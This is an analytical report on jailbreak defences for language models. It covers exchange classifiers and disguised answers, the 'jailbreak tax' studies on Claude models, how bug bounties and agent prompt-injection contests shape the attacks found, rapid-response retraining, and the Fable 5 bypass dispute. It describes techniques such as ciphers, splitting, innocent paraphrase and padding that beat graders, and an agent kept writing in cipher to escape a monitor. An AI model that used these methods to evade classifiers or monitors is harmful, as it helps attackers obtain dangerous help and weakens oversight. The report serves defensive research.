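Glukhov and colleagues' proof that a filter can't reliably stop disguised answers assumes that the filter has no access to the code used to disguise them. If an attacker explains the code in the prompt, an exchange classifier can read that explanation too, so the proof no longer rules out a reliable defence against that attack. Exchange classifiers should therefore be most effective against disguises that are explained in the prompt. The disguises most likely to survive are those that the guarded model can decode and the classifier can't, either because decoding requires knowledge the smaller classifier lacks or because it takes more reasoning than the classifier can do.

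Obfuscation could remain the leading family even if it now works much less often. In an invented example, attackers split their attempts equally between disguised answers, which succeed 2% of the time, and personas, which succeed 0.1% of the time. By the selection formula, disguised answers would make up 95% of the next round. If an exchange classifier halved the success rate of disguised answers and left that of personas unchanged, disguised answers would still make up 91%. Attackers have little reason to return to personas as long as the classifier blocks harmful answers in plain language.

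The red-teaming results can't confirm this prediction because Cunningham and colleagues don't sort the 21 vulnerabilities by technique. The later systems may have failed because of better disguises or for some other reason.

Splitting can survive in a more obvious way, if the attacker collects the pieces in separate conversations. An exchange classifier sees the whole of one conversation, so it can catch pieces that the model assembles there, or a danger that builds up over several messages. Providers still need other tools to catch pieces collected across conversations. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes one that entered public testing in November 2026 and looks for misuse spread across many requests. Anthropic also has Claude assess each conversation after every reply. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and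 colleagues, 2026) reports that on Claude Fable 5, these assessments flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated as potentially harmful, with a false-positive rate of 1%. A 1% false-positive rate would be far too high for blocking answers, but these flags only mark conversations for further review.

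## Do the surviving jailbreaks weaken the model's answers?

The disguises attackers use to get past Anthropic's classifiers give the model extra work, which may make its answers worse. Researchers call the loss in quality caused by a jailbreak the jailbreak tax. A defence that leaves only jailbreaks with a high tax still offers some protection when attackers get past it, because they receive worse help than the model could have given.

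### Empty jailbreaks

The idea that jailbreaks weaken a model's answers came from doubts about published success rates. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce a claim that translating questions into Scots Gaelic worked on GPT-4 43% of the time, but got mostly vague or incoherent answers. Many tests had counted any reply that wasn't a refusal as a success. Souly and colleagues instead separated a model's willingness to answer from its ability to answer well, and scored both empty answers and refusals as zero.

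To measure the jailbreaks' effect on ability alone, the researchers ran 37 of them on Dolphin, a model whose developers had removed its safety training. Dolphin would answer anyway, so any difference in quality had to come from that effect. They also gave GPT-4o 171 harmless multiple-choice questions with the jailbreaks applied. In both tests, the jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusals tended to produce the worst answers.

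Tests that look only for refusals can still be badly wrong. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated requests into rarely used languages and tried them on three small open models. The success rate was 96.0% when any reply without a typical refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7% when a language model judged whether the reply was specific and convincing. On one of the models, 31 of 50 replies only translated the request back into English, which clearly gives an attacker nothing new. The 2.7% is a rough figure because nobody had checked the judge against independent human labels.

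Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, gave the loss its name and a definition:

jailbreak tax = (accuracy without a jailbreak − accuracy with it) / accuracy without it

The tax is the relative loss in accuracy, so a fall from 80% to 60%, or 20 percentage points, is a tax of 25%. Few people can judge whether instructions for a weapon are correct, so the researchers used maths and biology questions with known answers. They made models refuse these questions, then jailbroke the models and compared their answers with those of the original models.

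The eight attacks tested varied widely in how much they reduced the model's accuracy. PAIR's rewritten prompts cut accuracy in maths by up to 92%, while many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of a compliant assistant, reduced accuracy very little. An attack's success rate did not predict how much accuracy the model lost.

PAIR had been one of the most effective attacks in the tests by Souly and colleagues, who scored answers for how specific and convincing they were. The two results are probably compatible, because a rewritten prompt can lead the model to answer a slightly different question. That answer may be specific and convincing but wrong, and a maths test with one correct answer exposes the error.

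### The first measurements on Claude

Cunningham and colleagues measured how much accuracy a model lost under two attacks that had become important against Anthropic's classifiers. Both attacks split the request into pieces and disguised the answer. Without them, Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2% of the questions in GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Its accuracy fell to 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other, relative losses of 56% and 34%. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%, only slightly below the model's score under the more damaging attack.

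Cunningham and colleagues found the difference between the two attacks worrying because if one disguise preserved much more of the model's ability than another, attackers could probably find others that preserved even more.

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026) extended the measurement to 28 jailbreaks and five Claude models. Fifteen came from Anthropic's bug bounty, five from government red-teamers and eight from published work. Nineteen used ciphers, and the other nine relied on techniques such as role-play, false instructions and machine-generated strings. The researchers used five multiple-choice tests, mainly on biology. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best score, as a persistent attacker would. They did the same without a jailbreak.

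The table compares the weakest model, Haiku 4.5, with the strongest, Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking effort, which lets it reason at length before answering. Accuracy with a jailbreak is the average over all 28 jailbreaks.

| Test | Haiku 4.5: accuracy without and with a jailbreak | Points lost | Relative loss | Opus 4.6: accuracy without and with a jailbreak | Points lost | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
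| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 64.6%, 39.1% | 25.5 | 39% | 92.4%, 87.3% | 5.1 | 6% |
| WMDP Bio (biosecurity knowledge) | 82.2%, 55.1% | 27.1 | 33% | 89.9%, 87.8% | 2.1 | 2% |
| VCT Text (virology) | 47.9%, 32.7% | 15.2 | 32% | 71.9%, 67.4% | 4.5 | 6% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 53.7%, 37.5% | 16.2 | 30% | 66.7%, 66.7% | 0.0 | 0% |
| CloningScenarios (DNA cloning) | 57.6%, 39.7% | 17.9 | 31% | 97.0%, 73.2% | 23.8 | 25% |
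| Average | | 20.4 | 33.1% | | 7.1 | 7.7% |

The relative loss fell from 33.1% to 7.7%, and the absolute loss from 20.4 points to 7.1. The two measures usually moved together, except on CloningScenarios, where the stronger model lost more points but a smaller share of its accuracy. This test accounts for two-thirds of the points that Opus 4.6 lost, and without it the model's average relative loss would be about 3.5%. The scores are consistent with a test of only 33 questions, in which each question would be worth about three points, so the size of this exception is uncertain.

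An attacker cares more about how accurate the jailbroken model is than about how much accuracy the jailbreak removed. On every test, Opus 4.6 with a jailbreak scored higher than Sonnet 4.5, released only months earlier, scored without one. Even a constant loss of accuracy would therefore offer less protection with each generation, because each new model starts from a higher accuracy.

These tests may understate how much a jailbreak weakens the answer to a real request. A model that doesn't understand a question can still guess the right option, and in the tests that used two messages, the options were in plain text. Someone seeking dangerous instructions needs the model to write a long, correct answer, often in disguise. But the tests may also overstate the effect, because Zhu and colleagues counted every question the model didn't answer correctly as a loss. That would include any question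 the model refused because of the jailbreak text, as GPT-3.5 did with the harmless sum.

All four researchers work for Anthropic and tested only Claude. They withheld the jailbreak templates, which makes the study hard for outsiders to repeat. Their conclusion doesn't flatter the company, though, because they recommend that developers stop relying on the jailbreak tax when arguing that a model is safe.

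### Why stronger models lose less

A model has to decode a cipher before it can answer the question inside. Zhu and colleagues examined GPQA transcripts from three models and found that success at decoding correlated strongly with correct answers (0.79). Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that defeated Haiku 4.5. Ciphers therefore weakened answers gradually less as models improved, while most of the other jailbreaks weakened them little from Sonnet 4 onwards.

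Base64-encoded prompts had shown the same pattern in 2023, when they worked on GPT-4 but hardly at all on GPT-3.5. As models get better at decoding, some disguises that used to produce nonsense start to produce usable answers.

Nikolić and colleagues had found no such benefit from capability. Among Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, jailbreaks generally weakened the larger models' answers about as much as the smaller models'. The difference between the studies may be due to the attacks they used. Several of Nikolić and colleagues' attacks used a language model to rephrase or translate the question, and if that changes its meaning, even a stronger model can't recover the original question. The jailbreaks in the Claude study used fixed templates and reversible ciphers, so a model that could decode them could still recover the original question.

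### Reasoning and recall

Jailbreaks also seem to interfere more with reasoning than with recall. Zhu and colleagues measured how much reasoning helps on each test by comparing a model's accuracy when it answered immediately with its best accuracy when it could reason first. Reasoning added about 1 point on WMDP Bio and 25 on GPQA Diamond. Averaged over all the models, jailbreaks caused a relative loss of 12.0% on WMDP Bio and 21.8% on GPQA Diamond.

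The researchers suggest that handling a complicated disguise uses some of the capacity a model needs for reasoning, and that small errors then build up over several steps. They didn't test this directly. The explanation fits a finding they cite from Guo, Sleight and Roger, that models can translate a cipher accurately and still reason poorly when they have to write their reasoning in it. Haiku 4.5 lost about as much on recall as on reasoning, probably because it often failed to decode the question.

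Five tests are too few to establish the pattern, and they differ in other ways. The largest average loss, about 25%, was on CloningScenarios, where reasoning added 17 points. But its questions are long, and the median jailbreak added nearly 16,000 tokens to them, compared with about 2,200 on GPQA Diamond. Across the 28 jailbreaks, those that added more tokens generally caused larger losses, so the added length may explain part of the difference between tests.

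Jailbreaks may weaken a model's performance more on longer tasks. In a preliminary experiment, Zhu and colleagues had a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training work as a research agent, using tools and delegating work to other agents. Nine jailbreaks reduced its score by 40% on average, compared with 8 to 15% for Opus 4.6 on the multiple-choice tests. When the researchers reused the original jailbreaks, the agent decoded its instructions once and then worked in plain language, which a monitor could easily have caught. They therefore told it to keep using the cipher throughout, and it complied only part of the time. A more carefully designed attack might reduce the score less.

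*AgentHarm* (2024), an older test of agents, found almost no loss in performance from jailbreaking. Under a template jailbreak, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.9% on the harmful tasks it didn't refuse, compared with 82% on similar harmless tasks. GPT-4o scored 84.2% and 89.9%. These results came from a single template. Much of the loss in the newer experiment probably came from making the agent disguise the task. If so, the loss for agents depends heavily on whether a monitor forces attackers to hide the whole task.

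### The cost of getting past the classifier

Zhu and colleagues also tested the 28 jailbreaks against Anthropic's latest exchange classifier. They applied each one to 25 harmful biology requests on Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and recorded how often the classifier let the exchange through.

Most of the jailbreaks almost never got through, whether they reduced the model's accuracy a lot or very little. Complex ciphers got through 52 to 92% of the time but reduced accuracy by about a third. One attack that presented the request as part of an official exercise got through 84% of the time on two of the three models and reduced accuracy by 10 to 14%. Only Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack, had a very high pass rate with almost no loss of accuracy.

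The average loss of 7.7% is therefore a poor guide to the loss attackers face when they have to beat this classifier, because it includes simple ciphers such as Base64. The strongest models read these ciphers with hardly any loss, but the classifier usually blocks them. Apart from the automated attack, the jailbreaks that often got through caused noticeably larger losses.

The selection formula can include the tax by multiplying a jailbreak's pass rate by the share of accuracy it preserves. In an invented example, a simple cipher gets through 2% of the time and preserves 98% of the model's accuracy, while a complex one gets through 70% of the time and preserves 67%. Per hundred attempts, they yield about 2 and 47 useful answers. If attackers start by using both equally, the complex cipher makes up 96% of the next round. Losing a third of the model's accuracy barely slows the complex cipher's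 spread, because the classifier blocks the simple one far more often.

The loss in answer quality matters more when attackers choose between jailbreaks that both get through. By the same calculation, the complex ciphers in the study would yield 35 to 61 useful answers per hundred attempts, while presenting the request as an official exercise would yield 72 to 76. Attackers who can recognise a good answer should therefore prefer the exercise. Non-experts who can't tell a correct answer from a confident mistake may keep using whatever gets a reply, in which case the weaker answers would reduce the harm without changing which jailbreaks spread.

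The pass rates include every exchange the classifier didn't block, even if the model misread the cipher and wrote something useless. Some of the apparent success of complex ciphers may therefore come from the same failures that weaken the model's answers. With only 25 requests, a measured rate of 52% is also compatible with a true rate of about 33% to 70%.

The results also can't show how common each kind of attack is. Zhu and colleagues chose the 28 jailbreaks to cover many techniques, so the fact that 19 use ciphers doesn't mean that two-thirds of real attacks do. Anthropic knew about all of these attacks when it tested them, so the low pass rates partly reflect how well it had dealt with known jailbreaks. Attackers who adapted these jailbreaks to the latest classifier might have done better.

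Attackers can also avoid this loss of accuracy by choosing a model with weaker defences. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tested combinations of known techniques on several companies' models in July 2026. They used at most one text or media disguise per prompt, because models often can't make sense of several at once. An answer counted only if it complied with the request, was relevant and contained at least half of the harmful details on a prepared list. Of 500 combinations designed by an experienced red-teamer, 385 worked on Grok 4.5 for more than three-quarters of the questions in at least one domain, and 231 did so on Gemini 3.1 Pro. None did on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The test measured detail and not accuracy, so some of the answers may have been wrong. But on Grok and Gemini, attackers had little need for the elaborate ciphers that reduced Claude's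 accuracy by a third.

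## What do bug bounties lead attackers to look for?

Bug bounties pay people to attack well-defended models that other attackers might avoid, so they supply much of the evidence about which jailbreaks still work on those models. But the organiser decides which attacks earn money, and red-teamers have little reason to pursue the others, even if they work. The jailbreaks found through a bounty therefore depend on its rules as well as on the model's defences.

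### How a jailbreak bounty works

Most jailbreak bounties admit people by invitation. For OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025), applicants gave their affiliation, their track record and a 150-word plan, and OpenAI also invited biology red-teamers it already trusted. The organiser sets a fixed list of forbidden questions. OpenAI set ten, and participants had to find one prompt that got answers to all of them in a new chat without triggering moderation.

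OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got all ten questions answered, and $10,000 to the first team that did it with several prompts. It could also make smaller awards for partial successes. Participants signed a non-disclosure agreement that covered every prompt, answer, finding and message.

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) reviews 228 red-teaming exercises and methods. Their instructions range from asking for any harmful behaviour to naming a single subject, and from one line to several hundred words. Two exercises can therefore turn up different techniques even if the defences are equally strong.

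### Why the payments favour reusable methods

Paying for universal jailbreaks should draw red-teamers towards reusable methods and away from one-off tricks, though this is inferred from the rules rather than measured. Under OpenAI's GPT-5 terms, a red-teamer with an equal chance of winning either main prize can expect to earn more for their time by looking for one prompt that works on all ten questions, as long as this takes less than two and a half times as long as finding a separate prompt for each.

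The payments should also favour some families of jailbreak over others. A persona or a cipher can be used with almost any question, while an innocent pretext often has to fit the specific request. Gradual escalation is also hard to condense into one prompt for a new chat. If the payments do have this effect, bounties of this kind will find fewer innocent pretexts and multi-turn attacks than real attackers use.

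Sharma and colleagues used a simple model of a task with many steps to illustrate why Anthropic wanted universal jailbreaks. At each step, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer and otherwise gets partial information. With ten independent steps, the chance of getting a detailed answer at every step is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. A universal jailbreak would greatly raise that chance, because a method that worked on one step would probably work on the others.

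Willison (2025) objected that a jailbreak for only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. This is fair, particularly for an attacker with some expertise who is missing only one or two steps. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) proposes rules that would give more weight to such gaps. Under these rules, red-teamers could start with the easiest requests, submit answers repeatedly and receive a score between 0 and 1 each time.

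### Anthropic's invited programme

In summer 2024, Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* offered up to $15,000 for "novel, universal jailbreak attacks" on an unreleased system, the prototype of its constitutional classifiers. The payment for each report rose with the number of questions the jailbreak got answered, so a partial jailbreak could earn something.

Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people, based on their available time, experience and ethical judgement. About 183 became active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Sharma and colleagues estimated from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. They calibrated this estimate with hours that 69 participants reported, so it may be too high.

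Participants submitted 113 reports. None answered all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model, although nine answered more than six. When the researchers required the full detail of an unprotected answer, no report answered more than five. More than 30 reports answered the easiest question, but only four answered the hardest.

In a survey, participants said they had tried gradual escalation, role-play, encodings, text inside images, splitting and templates such as DAN. But Sharma and colleagues note that well-known universal jailbreaks, including many-shot jailbreaking and a prompt called "God-Mode", were absent from the successful reports. Both work on models without classifiers, even when the request is openly harmful.

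The absence of familiar attacks is weaker evidence than it seems. Anthropic had asked for novel attacks, so experienced red-teamers had less reason to submit familiar ones. The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far more than a usable system would, so it would have stopped many openly harmful requests anyway.

### Attacks on the scoring

The most successful reports relied on rewording questions to sound innocent and on very long answers. Both techniques exploited weaknesses in the scoring more than in the classifiers. For each question, one language model had listed the key points that usually appear in an unprotected model's answers, and another counted how many of them a submitted answer contained.

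Red-teamers paraphrased questions by replacing dangerous terms with harmless or vaguer ones. The model then answered a related but more general question, and its answer could still contain many of the points on the grader's list. Long answers helped because they covered more topics. The grader was instructed to count a point even if it was buried in irrelevant text, which made harmful information harder to hide from the grader but also rewarded padding.

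One report answered a question about a toxin by combining general answers about plant chemistry. It scored 5 out of 12, just enough to count as half the detail of an unprotected answer. Another scored 8 with a prompt that named neither the toxin nor its source, while an unprotected model's answer scored 10. When Sharma and colleagues read the high-scoring reports, they judged many of the answers much less useful to an attacker than their scores suggested. Anthropic was assessing its own system, but the published examples support that judgement.

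Anthropic traced another bounty report, which had looked like a universal jailbreak, to an error in how it had deployed the system. After the output classifier flagged an answer, users could still receive up to 128 more tokens. The classifier had worked, but this error, unlike a flaw in the scoring, could have helped a real attacker.

For red-teamers, the success rate in the selection formula is the rate at which attacks pass the grader. Paraphrase and padding can therefore spread among them even if these techniques rarely give real attackers useful answers. Participants learned which of their answers had passed and could resubmit each report once, so they had some opportunity to adapt to the grader.

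### The public challenge of February 2025

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by constitutional classifiers. Participants had to pass eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. Two days after the start, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass them all and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

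| | Invited programme | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active | 339 |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours | 3,700 hours |
| Duration | About two months | Seven days |
| Questions | 10, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 8, on chemical weapons |
| Feedback | Mostly one retry per report | Automated grader that users could rerun |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One |
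| Successful techniques, according to Anthropic | Innocent paraphrase, very long answers | Ciphers and encodings, role-play, word substitution, prompt injection |

Anthropic's chart also shows 339 people passing the first level, so the number of participants probably leaves out those who failed there. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them, a team of two, had a universal jailbreak. Another had a borderline universal jailbreak, which needed substantial changes for some questions and included parts of the answer to the last one. The remaining two used several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

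The one universal jailbreak found in the public challenge doesn't show that the public system was weaker than the prototype. If red-teamers had found universal jailbreaks at the same rate per hour in both tests, a single discovery would have had about a 44% chance of occurring in the public challenge.

### Why did the successful techniques differ?

The two lists of techniques overlap, because replacing sensitive words with innocent ones is a form of paraphrase. But ciphers, encodings and role-play did much better in the public challenge, most likely because the public system was less strict. It probably used Anthropic's newer chemical-weapons classifiers, which refused far fewer ordinary requests, so some disguised requests that the prototype would have blocked could get through.

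Quicker feedback may also have helped. A cipher has to hide the answer from the classifier without confusing the model, and red-teamers could keep adjusting it using the automated grader's feedback on whether each answer had enough detail. They could also use that feedback to exploit the grader by padding answers, but Anthropic doesn't list padding among the successful strategies. The grading errors it describes went against participants. The grader refused to assess about 1% of submissions overall and 10% on one question, though correcting these errors would have changed only 0.26% of results.

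Part of the difference may come from how Anthropic described the results. The paper on the invited programme discusses the highest-scoring reports, while the post on the public challenge lists successful strategies but does not give how often each one worked or which ones the winners used. Still, the public challenge gave a better indication of how later attacks would work, because disguised answers became one of the main ways to get past Anthropic's classifiers.

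### Later bounties for universal jailbreaks

Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) announced a programme that raised the top reward to $25,000. The programme tested updated classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet until 18 May 2025, and participants then moved to a new programme for Claude Opus 4. These later programmes produced the serious vulnerabilities that Cunningham and colleagues counted. Anthropic also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks for biological threats that people had found on social media and other public forums, so contributors could now report attacks they had not invented.

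OpenAI has kept its biology bounties focused on reusable prompts. The *Bio bug bounty* for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks, offered the same two main prizes as the GPT-5 bounty. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the questions to five and dropped the fixed prize for answering them with several prompts, which makes one-off prompts even less rewarding.

In July 2026, OpenAI turned this bounty into an ongoing private programme, added GPT-5.6 and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Its announcement gives no results from the earlier rounds. OpenAI may have raised the reward because universal jailbreaks had become harder to find, or because it considered them more dangerous in newer models.

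### The cyber jailbreak programme

On 30 June 2026, Anthropic announced a HackerOne programme for jailbreaks that get Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. Participants in an earlier external bounty for Fable 5 had found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, according to SecurityWeek. The new programme invited reports of any potential cyber jailbreak, so a narrow one like the code-fixing technique that led to the government's restrictions could qualify.

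The announcement gives no payment terms, but Anthropic's draft severity scale suggests which reports the company would take most seriously. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools is rated informational, however widely it works. One that works on only one software vulnerability scores zero for breadth but can still score highly for what it adds to an attacker's abilities. If Anthropic based its rewards on this scale, red-teamers would have more reason to check that an answer was useful and less reason to pad it. Neither the announcement nor the later post on the scale reports any results from the programme.

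### Contests for attacks on agents

Some contests now target AI agents, which take actions for a user. Contestants hide instructions in the web pages, emails or files that an agent reads, a technique called indirect prompt injection. These attacks exploit some of the same weaknesses as jailbreaks, such as a model's tendency to follow instructions from the wrong source, but they aren't strictly jailbreaks because the user isn't the attacker.

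The security company Gray Swan started its largest red teaming contest on 20 October 2026. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the contest offers $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, and adds new scenarios every week until 2 November. A human participant must supervise every AI agent being tested. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that attacks on agents take more technical skill than attacks on chatbots, so fewer people can do this work. Kahn's article appeared on the opening day, before there were any results.

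*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on an earlier Gray Swan contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 of the attempts succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several companies' models, so red-teamers could reuse methods here too.

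In most scenarios, software checked whether the agent had taken the forbidden action, and a language model judged whether its reply to the user concealed the attack. Padding is unlikely to fool the software, because the agent either takes the action or doesn't. Attackers could still exploit the language model's judgement.

The share of attempts that succeeded stayed roughly constant for each model during the contest. Under the selection formula, it should have risen if participants had copied one another's most successful attacks. The constant rate is only weak evidence against copying, because Dziemian and colleagues removed identical attacks on the same model and scenario, and participants could move to new scenarios. Gray Swan's general rules, at least in 2025, banned participants from sharing jailbreaks before it awarded the prizes, which may have limited copying. They also banned automated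 tools, so a contest under these rules would provide little evidence about automated search.

### Paying for variety

Rewarding people for the number of successful attacks can encourage them to repeat one trick. In a large contest in spring 2025, nearly 2,000 participants made 1.8 million attacks on AI agents, and more than 62,000 succeeded, according to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*. Gray Swan's *Agent Red Teaming* offered faster access to job interviews to the ten people with the highest number of successful attacks, so a participant could move up the ranking by using the same method on many models and scenarios.

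*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment that shows why this repetition matters. Researchers ran two automated attack tools against the same small model. One produced 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. They then trained the model separately on each collection and tested both versions on 40 difficult tasks with three new attacks. The version trained on the larger collection failed on 19 tasks against the most effective new attack, and the other version failed on 11.

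The researchers found a similar result in three of their four set-ups. They suspected that the larger collection mostly repeated a few tricks in different words, and built a system that gives the attacking tool an extra reward for a new technique. The experiment used only 40 tasks and no human red-teamers, but a bounty that pays for each success could have the same problem.

A bounty could also pay for new techniques, if judges could agree on what counts as new. Gray Swan tried this on a small scale in its *DEF CON 33* contest, with four $250 prizes for the attacks the judges found most interesting. Such a bounty should find more families of attacks than one for universal jailbreaks, but it might also pay for unusual attacks that pose little danger.

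### The case for and against secrecy

Keeping a working jailbreak secret stops it from spreading while the provider prepares a defence. This matters most for universal jailbreaks, because someone with little skill could copy one and use it for many requests. On Anthropic's draft severity scale, a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero for how easily attackers can find it, and a public technique gets the full score.

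But secrecy also prevents outsiders from learning which jailbreak families still work. OpenAI's GPT-5 agreement covered findings as well as prompts, so participants needed permission to publish even a general account of what had succeeded. If a company announces no results, outsiders can't tell whether everyone failed or several people won. They also can't check whether a new defence stopped a whole family or just one version of it.

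Secrecy may also slow defenders at other companies. Dziemian and colleagues found that some prompt injections worked on several companies' models, and the same is probably true of some jailbreaks. If one company learns of such a technique under a confidentiality agreement, its competitors may remain vulnerable until someone rediscovers it.

Public claims of jailbreaks aren't always reliable. Kovacs reports that Anthropic investigated a researcher's claimed jailbreak of Fable 5 and concluded that some of the outputs had not come from that model. It said the others contained only general, already public information. Anthropic had records that outsiders lacked, but it was also defending its own product. An independent judge would help in such disputes. According to Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute reviewed participants' appeals against the automated scoring in the 2025 agent contest.

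Some organisers share part of their data. Dziemian and colleagues gave each AI company the attacks on its own models and on open ones, and gave the British and American government institutes the full collection. They published 95 attacks on Qwen, an open model, that had not worked on any closed model. This limits the danger, but the public sees only attacks that the closed models resisted. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025) was more open and presented the contest's data as a resource for other researchers.

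Providers could also publish the number of attempts and successes for each family of techniques, without the prompts. Anthropic has named successful techniques but has not published these counts for its two tests of the early classifiers. Outsiders could use the counts to see which families a defence had weakened, though attackers would also get a hint about where to look next.

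## What happens after a provider learns of a jailbreak?

A provider may learn of a new jailbreak from only a few examples, found through a bounty report, a partner's tests or its own monitoring. If it blocks just those examples, attackers can reword them, as ChatGPT users did after OpenAI's early patches. So the provider has to work out what other prompts the same technique could produce and block those too, without blocking too many harmless requests that look similar.

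### Rapid response

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested a way to defend against similar jailbreaks using as little as one example. A language model reads a successful jailbreak, summarises its strategy and writes many similar prompts that ask for other harmful things. The provider then retrains an input classifier on these and harmless prompts, leaving the main model unchanged.

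The researchers used six attacks: PAIR, ReNeLLM, Crescendo, many-shot jailbreaking, ciphers, and an instruction override called Skeleton Key. For each attack, they also prepared a variant, such as a different code for the cipher attack, and kept it out of the training data. The classifier, Llama Guard 2, protected GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B in turn.

Given one example of each attack, the retrained classifier reduced the success rate of the original attacks by 99.6% and of the unseen variants by 93.6%, averaged over the models. Most of the benefit came from the generated prompts. About 12% of all attacks still succeeded when the researchers trained the classifier on copies of the single example, compared with about 1.3% when they used 1,000 generated prompts per attack.

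In one of the four other methods Peng and colleagues tried, a language model wrote text patterns that matched the known prompts. These patterns reduced the success rate of the original attacks more than 15-fold after one example, but they did much worse on the variants, a weakness that blocklists also had in 2023.

Even the retrained classifier would push attackers towards variants. Suppose the original attacks and the variants start out equally common and equally successful. After the update, the originals succeed at 0.4% of their old rate and the variants at 6.4%. By the selection formula, variants would make up 94% of the next round.

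The experiment favoured the defence in several ways. The researchers had fixed the variants in advance, so nobody adapted them to the retrained classifier. The harmless training prompts and the prompts for measuring false positives both came from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this probably helped keep false positives low. Although they called the method rapid, they measured how many examples it needs, not how long a company would take to find a jailbreak, test a new classifier and release it.

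They also warn that a fix that arrives the next day is too late if a single answer can cause serious harm. The approach works better when an attacker needs a long series of answers, because the provider may notice and respond before much harm occurs.

### The Fable 5 case

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public, with classifiers to keep users away from the model's hacking abilities.

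Researchers at Amazon soon found a way past those classifiers. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about another subject, and they encouraged him to raise it with the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies contacted the administration, according to *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026).

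A source at Anthropic told Axios that officials called at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an export control order that barred it from giving access to any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone that night.

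The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened before the order. Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official accuses the company of not taking the request seriously enough. A source close to Anthropic says in the same article that the government gave no details and that the company never refused to fix anything.

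On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. According to DW, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote in a letter that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

### How dangerous was the bypass?

Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert and founder of Luta Security. She describes it in the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave the models open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to fix it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts for testing the repairs.

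Moussouris argues that this wasn't a bypass. Defenders need a model that can repair code, explain why the repair matters and check that it works. Dozens of security experts signed an open letter against the order. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* quotes their view that Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good".

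Anthropic reports that in one case, Fable 5 also wrote code that demonstrated how to exploit a flaw. But every model the company tested could write the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could also find the flaws that Fable 5 had found.

Officials took a much more serious view. According to Fox Business, they believed the workaround unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. On 26 June, the think tank CNAS (2026) still described the severity as contested.

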